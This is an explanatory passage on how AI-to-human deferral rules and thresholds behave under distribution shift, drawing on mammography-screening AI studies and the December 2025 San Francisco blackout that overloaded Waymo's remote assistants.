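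The test used 100,000 news articles in four categories and three simulated experts. Each expert at first knew two categories and guessed on the others, then gradually switched to different categories. Each was also unavailable at times. The router kept choosing experts who did well on the articles they received, and its overall accuracy rose during the test. The stated schedule implies that it chose at random for about 6% of the articles.

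In a hospital, random choices of this kind would include random diagnoses, which no one would accept. The hospital could limit the randomness to sending extra films to a radiologist, but the published guarantee would not automatically apply to that version. The guarantee also requires that the router's choices don't affect the sequence of cases or the experts' accuracy, so it doesn't cover a radiologist who gets tired because the router has sent too many films.

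### How a router changes the reader's work

A radiologist's accuracy may change simply because the hospital has switched on the router. The router was trained on readings from when the radiologist read every film, but now the radiologist sees only the films the router sends.

Part of the resulting change in human accuracy affects only the average. With the old case mix and a 20% limit on human time, the radiologist's accuracy drops from 89.5% on all films to 87.5% on the deferred films, because half of the deferred films are C films. The radiologist's accuracy on each kind of film stays the same.

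But a stream of hard films may also tire the reader, which would lower accuracy on each kind of film. In the tests by Mou and colleagues, the human's accuracy depends only on the position in the session, so a human who receives few cases tires as fast as one who receives them all. They point to another 2026 method, *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, which models accuracy as depending on how much work the person has already done. A router of that kind can account for the possibility that deferring a film now may make the radiologist less accurate on the next one.

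The share of films that show disease also changes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 films show pneumonia. The AI keeps the 800 that look healthiest, including four with pneumonia, and the radiologist reads the other 200. Of the films the radiologist reads, 23% now show pneumonia, compared with 5% of all 1,000.

People adjust to such changes, and to some extent they should. If a missed case and a false alarm are equally bad, the best reader reports pneumonia when the evidence on the film is more than (1 − p)/p times as likely with pneumonia as without it, where p is the share of films with pneumonia. That ratio is 19 when p is 5% and 3.3 when it is 23%. Suppose the strength of the evidence follows a bell curve in each group, with the averages three standard deviations apart. The reader who follows this rule then behaves as follows:

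| Share of films with pneumonia | Pneumonia missed | False alarms on healthy films |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 0.7% |
| 23% | 14% | 2.9% |

The reader's eyesight and knowledge are the same in both rows. But a router trained on the old readings would underestimate the reader's accuracy on films with pneumonia and overestimate it on healthy ones.

Psychologists call the tendency to miss rare targets the prevalence effect. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for a target among other objects. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

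Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found a similar difference among radiologists in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of those cancers. When radiologists read the same 100 cases in a test session, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. A test session differs from clinical work in other ways too, so the rarity of cancer may not explain the whole gap, but the volunteers' results also suggest that rarity matters.

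These numbers are large enough to reverse a deferral decision. Suppose an AI misses 20% of cancers. If the developers measure the radiologists on a dataset in which half the cases are cancers, the radiologists seem to miss fewer than the AI. They may miss more than the AI if the router then sends them cases in which cancer is rare. How common disease is among the human's cases depends partly on the system's design. A router that leaves the clearly healthy cases to the AI makes disease more common among them, while one that lets the AI report the obvious cancers makes it rarer.

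This share changes again whenever the case mix shifts, the threshold changes or the router is retrained. Developers should therefore measure human accuracy on the cases people will actually receive, and measure it again when those cases change. A hospital could also mix in some old films with known diagnoses without telling the radiologist which ones they are. If 2 of the 200 deferred films show disease, adding ten old films that do would raise the share from 1% to almost 6% and give the radiologist about 5% more to read. Because the hospital already knows the diagnoses, it would also learn the same day how many of the ten the radiologist had missed.

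## Shifts observed in breast screening and robotaxi services

Breast-screening programmes have also recorded what happens to an AI's thresholds when the images change. They take the same four views of every woman for years, occasionally replace their machines, and track who later has cancer. In most countries outside the United States, two people read each mammogram and a panel settles disagreements. The programme then recalls women with suspicious findings for further tests. Screening finds cancer in fewer than one woman in a hundred, so readers spend most of their time confirming that women are healthy. An AI that could safely clear the obviously normal mammograms would save them a lot of work.

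### How decision referral works

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, proposed a form of deferral called decision referral. The AI gives each examination a score s between 0 and 1, with higher scores for more suspicious films. Two thresholds then determine who decides:

s < t_low: the AI classifies the examination as normal

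t_low ≤ s ≤ t_high: a radiologist decides

s > t_high: the AI classifies the examination as suspicious

The researchers set both thresholds on past examinations from six German sites. They tried several pairs and chose the one that most improved cancer detection without adding false alarms. At the lower threshold they chose, the AI would miss 3% of the cancers in those data, and at the upper one it would flag 2% of the healthy women.

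The radiologists' accuracy affects only the choice of these two numbers. For each film, the rule uses the AI's score and does not estimate whether a radiologist would do better. It is therefore closer to Chow's confidence rule than to a jointly trained router, as are the other screening systems in this section.

The table shows results for 82,851 examinations from two more sites. Sensitivity is the share of cancers flagged, and specificity is the share of healthy women cleared.

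| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Examinations the AI clears alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | none |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral, chosen thresholds | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Decision referral, AI clears more | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Decision referral, AI clears fewer | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The AI was worse than a radiologist overall but better on the films where its score was extreme, so combining the two beat using either alone. The chosen thresholds also performed similarly at the new sites, where the AI cleared 63.0% of examinations, compared with 60.7% in test data from the original six. But this was a simulation on old films, and it assumed that nobody would correct the AI's decisions. It also left out cancers that both original readers had missed.

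With a fixed threshold, the AI clears fewer films if new images get higher scores, so radiologists have more to read and more false warnings to deal with. If new images get lower scores, the AI clears films that a person should have seen. A programme will notice the extra work within days, but the missed cancers may take years to appear.

### Thresholds in live use

In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed a commercial version of this system at 12 German sites from July 2021 to February 2023. The developers had used past German data to set its thresholds so that it would tag about 60% of examinations as normal and issue a warning on 1.5%.

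Among 461,818 women, the AI system tagged 56.7% as normal and triggered a warning for 1.5%. If radiologists had read only the untagged examinations, they would have had about 8% more work than planned. This drift is small, especially given that the developers updated the AI models three times during the study. The average could still hide larger changes at individual sites or on one of the five makes of machine.

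This AI affected patients, but radiologists made every decision. They saw its "normal" tags and got a warning if they had called a highly suspicious film normal. With its help they found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled women at about the same rate.

Radiologists also found cancer in 45 women whose mammograms the AI had tagged as normal, or 1.6% of all the cancers found. If the tags had been final, screening would have missed those cancers, but Eisemann and colleagues calculated that detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, compared with the 17.6% they observed.

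Radiologists could choose for each examination whether to use the AI's viewer, and they could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some read the tagged films in the viewer and switched to other software for the difficult ones, so the researchers had to weight the examinations to make the two groups comparable.

### When a machine changes the scores

Thresholds did much worse in north-east Scotland. Researchers there ran Mia, another commercial AI, on stored mammograms from 55,916 women screened between 2016 and 2019, without affecting anyone's care. Mia's developer had trained it on images from several manufacturers' machines but had never evaluated it on the model used in the region. The results below are for the 45,444 women whose mammograms were not used for recalibration.

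| Reader | Women recalled | Cancers flagged, out of 303 |
|---|---|---|
| Mia, preset threshold | 48.3% | 298 |
| Mia, recalibrated thresholds | 13.0% | 277 |
| First human reader | 5.4% | 261 |

Recalibration would have spared about 16,000 women a recall but missed 21 more cancers. Although the cut-off was in the wrong place, Mia still gave nearly all women with cancer higher scores than most healthy women, with a ranking score of 95% on the full set of films.

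However, a single new threshold for the region was not enough. When the researchers plotted recalls by month, they found a sudden jump on each of four machines, at different dates. The image files showed that each jump coincided with a software upgrade. With the same threshold, Mia's monthly recall rate was 8–13% on the old software and 24–39% on the new. The developer then set the threshold at 0.27 for the old software and 0.43 for the new.

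The human readers' recall rate barely changed: it was 4% to 7% a month before the upgrades and 3% to 8% after. Because the machines were upgraded on different dates, a sudden change in the women screened is also an unlikely explanation. The right decision for each woman had presumably stayed the same, but the fixed threshold no longer produced it.

Scores can also differ between machines in use at the same time. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran a commercial AI on 22,673 past mammograms from a Swiss programme that used three machines. The AI scored each examination from 0 to 100, and again its scores affected no patients. The researchers chose the threshold that maximised sensitivity plus specificity, first for all machines together and then for each one.

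| Machine | Median score | Flagged at the shared threshold of 23 | Cancers flagged | Own threshold | Flagged at own threshold | Cancers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 10 | 23.5% | 67 of 74 | 37 | 12.9% | 65 of 74 |
| Philips | 3 | 5.0% | 23 of 35 | 16 | 8.4% | 27 of 35 |
| GE | 8 | 22.7% | 19 of 21 | 30 | 17.2% | 19 of 21 |
| All | 7 | 18.6% | 109 of 130 | | 12.7% | 111 of 130 |

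Scores on the Philips machine were about ten points lower than on the other two, even after adjusting for age, breast density and medical history. A downward shift is more dangerous than an upward one, because a system that cleared every film scoring below 23 would have cleared a third of the Philips cancers. The AI flagged 18.6% of women overall, which was far too many. Someone who watched only that figure would have missed the Philips problem and probably raised the threshold, making it worse.

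The gain from separate thresholds is probably somewhat exaggerated, since Blum and colleagues chose and tested them on the same films, and the films from two of the machines showed few cancers. Their criterion also weights sensitivity and specificity equally, which few screening programmes would accept. Even with a separate threshold for the Philips machine, the AI missed eight of the 35 cancers on that machine's films. Blum and colleagues suspect that the developers trained the AI on too few images from this machine, and suggest that a programme may have to stop using an AI on some devices.

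### Calibrating on the wrong women

A programme can also get the threshold wrong from the start by setting it on women or mammography machines unlike its own. Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, using three commercial AIs and past Swedish mammograms. In each test, they set the threshold so that the AI found as many cancers as two radiologists did in a mismatched sample, then applied it to the target sample. The table shows the change relative to a threshold set on the target sample, with the range across the three AIs.

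| Threshold set on | Applied to | Cancers detected | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE images | Philips images | 11% to 33% more | 63% to 442% more |
| Philips images | GE images | 13% to 33% fewer | 39% to 78% fewer |
| Women aged 40 to 49 | All ages | 19% to 36% more | 130% to 232% more |
| All but the densest breasts | All women | 6% to 7% more | 27% to 35% more |

Of the tests in the hospital example, the age test is the closest to covariate shift, because age describes the patient rather than the machine. All three AIs were less accurate on younger women. To match the radiologists on that group, an AI probably needs a low threshold, which produces many false alarms among older women.

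A change of manufacturer worsened performance the most, but how much depended on the AI. When Schurz and colleagues applied thresholds for GE images to Philips images, false positives rose by 63% for one AI and by more than 430% for the other two.

Whether a GE threshold gives too many or too few alarms on Philips images also depends on the AI. In Sweden, it gave too many. In Switzerland, the best GE threshold was nearly twice the best Philips one, so it would have given too few. The two studies also used different machine models and threshold targets, but the contrast is a good reason not to carry a correction over from one AI to another. A hospital has to measure the scores for its own combination of AI and machine.

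### Resetting a threshold before the outcomes arrive

These corrections used films whose outcomes were already known. A programme that has just installed an AI has to work without such films. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) describe such a case, with Google's system in England, in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

On past films from 115,973 women at five screening services, the system flagged 54.1% of the cancers that appeared within 39 months, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. Its specificity was only slightly lower than the reader's. The researchers then ran it for 9,266 women at 12 sites of two London services in the winter of 2023–24, without letting its output influence anyone's care.

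The researchers had set a separate threshold for each screening service using data from 2016. After about two weeks, they compared the share of women the AI would have recalled with the share the first reader recalled, and moved the thresholds.

| | Service 1: AI / first reader | Service 2: AI / first reader |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds from 2016 data | 11.3% / 3.8% | 12.3% / 5.3% |
| After the reset | 6.7% / 4.7% | 10.0% / 4.7% |

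The AI was meant to recall at most 2 percentage points more women than the first reader. The first service only just met this target after the reset, but in the second the gap was still 5.3 points.

The gap matters because the researchers planned for the AI to replace the second reader, with a panel of people settling its disagreements with the first. With the original threshold at the first service, the AI and the first reader must have disagreed on at least 7.5% of women. In the older data, when both readers were human, that service sent only 3.9% to its panel. So a shift in the AI's scores can use up some of the human time the AI was supposed to save.

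Kelly and colleagues name several causes. Some sites had newer machines, and in the past data the AI recalled 10.9% of women screened on a newer Hologic model but 6.3% on an older one. Human readers had also become better at clearing healthy women, especially at the second service, which widened the gap between them and the AI. There were also more cancers among the women screened after the reset than before it. The study can't separate these effects. But with the same short follow-up, the AI's ranking score was 98% on both the past and the new data, so it had apparently kept its ability to rank the films.

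The recall rate was practical to adjust because no outcomes were available, but it doesn't show how many cancers the new thresholds would miss. The whole London test included 73 cancers, so it could measure a sensitivity of 90% only to within about 7 percentage points.

Adjusting a threshold to restore an expected rate also assumes that the patients haven't changed much. In the hospital example with unlimited human time, the router defers 30% of films before the mining town's patients arrive and should defer 60% afterwards. Suppose the hospital sees the increase, blames a new scanner, and resets the threshold to return deferrals to 30%. The radiologist then reads only the C films, and the AI gets all the B films. Accuracy is 87.5%, whereas it would have been 90.5% with the original threshold.

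The London services could check for this mistake because a person read every film. If the women had become much more likely to have cancer, the first reader should have recalled more of them too. A hospital that lets the AI decide films alone loses this comparison unless it also sends a random sample of those films to a radiologist.

### Whether a new machine causes covariate shift

A software upgrade changes P(x), but it may also change how likely a given image is to show cancer, in which case the shift is not purely covariate. For example, if the new software increases contrast, healthy tissue may produce a pattern that used to come mainly from tumours.

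Screening in Scotland found cancer in 0.8% of the women. Even if Mia had flagged every woman with cancer, 8% of the flagged women would have had it at a recall rate of 10%, and less than 3% at a recall rate of 30%. A score above the same threshold was therefore much weaker evidence of cancer after the upgrade. For a rule that uses only the score, this is concept shift, even if the women are the same.

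Including the software version in x would make the relation stable again, since the rule could then treat old and new images separately. But no historical film comes from the new version, so the old and new data don't overlap. Separate thresholds work only because someone collects new films and measures the scores again.

A new machine could also change how well people read mammograms. There was no sign of this in Scotland, where the first reader flagged 85% of cancers before the upgrades and 88% after, though the second figure is based on only 66 cancers. None of these studies tested a jointly trained router, which would also have to estimate the reader's accuracy from the altered images.

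### The San Francisco power cut

In breast screening, the AI's scores changed while people continued to read every mammogram. On 20 December 2025, by contrast, Waymo's robotaxis in San Francisco seem to have dealt with most of the unusual cases, but they sent more requests for human help than the company's staff could handle.

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city's customers, and many traffic signals went dark. According to Waymo's post from that week, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that they may go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a spike in requests for confirmation created a backlog, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

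Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a later filing to California's regulator. The first signals failed around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual number and answers slowed down. Some cars stood still at junctions, and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these, the car later drove on by itself. The count includes some stops caused by ordinary traffic rather than dark signals.

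Requests that arrive together are much harder to staff for than the same number spread over time. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants at any one time for a fleet of 3,000 cars in February 2026, though the ratio may have been different in December. Suppose each car needs an assistant 1% of the time, independently of the others. On average, 30 cars need one at once, and the number almost never exceeds 50, so 70 assistants are enough. If 400 of the cars are in a blackout and each needs an assistant 20% of the time, those cars alone need an average of 80 assistants, and the rest of the fleet needs another 26.

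The hospital's old 20% rule overloaded the radiologist in the same way once the mining town's patients arrived. Waymo acknowledges a similar problem with its confirmation requests. It introduced them as a precaution early in its deployment and found that they worked in smaller outages, but said afterwards that it was adapting them to the size of its fleet.

Waiting also caused further delays. Unlike a film in a radiologist's queue, a car that stops at a junction blocks the traffic behind it, including other robotaxis. Under a queue-aware rule like the one described earlier, the cars would have requested help less often as the backlog grew. Waymo's cars instead waited until someone answered.

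### What the city recorded and what critics said

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) cites 42 separate reports of incidents with autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight that day, compared with six the previous Saturday. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent most of that time on hold, including much of one 53-minute call. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The agency thinks its figures are too low because staff had more urgent things to do than file reports.

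These records only partly fit Waymo's timeline. Firefighters had to move one of its cars at the burning substation soon after 2:20 p.m., and dispatchers were calling the hotline from about 3 p.m., two hours before the surge in requests that Waymo describes. The records don't show why those cars had stopped, so the early incidents may have had other causes. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m. Waymo had already suspended new rides by then, but some of its cars were still on the streets.

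Fortune quoted Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, who called the event an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have stopped the service as soon as its cars began to have problems. Almost an hour passed between the surge and the suspension, which gives his view some support.

Before Waymo published its own explanation, Smith suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the cars might have lost their wireless connection or rejected the advice they received, or that the company might have been poor at sorting and assigning requests once there were too many. Waymo's account points to the overload, but it doesn't show how well the company managed the queue. Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which the company answers requests matters. Helping the car at the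 front of a jam may free five others that would stay stuck if a car in the middle were helped first.

Waymo has published the number of stops but not the number of requests or the waiting times, so outsiders can't tell whether it was slightly short of remote staff during the overload or would have needed several times as many. When a US senator asked seven companies about their remote staff, none disclosed how often those workers step in, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

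Dark signals became far more common that day, but the right way to cross an otherwise normal junction with a dark signal presumably stayed the same, so to that extent this was covariate shift. Traffic also became disorderly, and police directed it by hand at some junctions, so the safest action at a given junction may have changed too. The confirmation requests appear to have followed a rule that engineers set as a precaution, so the outage is evidence about human capacity but provides little evidence of how a learned router would behave.

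### What Waymo changed

Waymo told the regulator about two changes. An internal alert now goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so that staff can react sooner. This is a simple form of the monitoring described earlier. The company can also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives cars there more context for a dark signal, so they send fewer requests.

The second change gives the cars a feature they had lacked, a marker that lets them treat a blackout differently from a single dark signal. A single dark signal might be a local fault or a misreading by the car, and asking a person causes little delay when few other cars are asking. In a blackout, the dark signal is almost certainly real, and every request delays the others. However, the cars may now cross some junctions without help where a person would have told them to wait, and Waymo has published no figures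 on how often that happens.

San Francisco's agencies asked the regulator to require emergency plans that grow with fleet size, joint exercises with the city, and access to data on where cars stop and for how long. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman similarly argued that regulators should demand proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake.

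A marker for blackouts does not help with other conditions. In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). The same week, the company issued a recall in the form of a software update, partly because of how its cars handled junctions where a person was directing traffic (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*).
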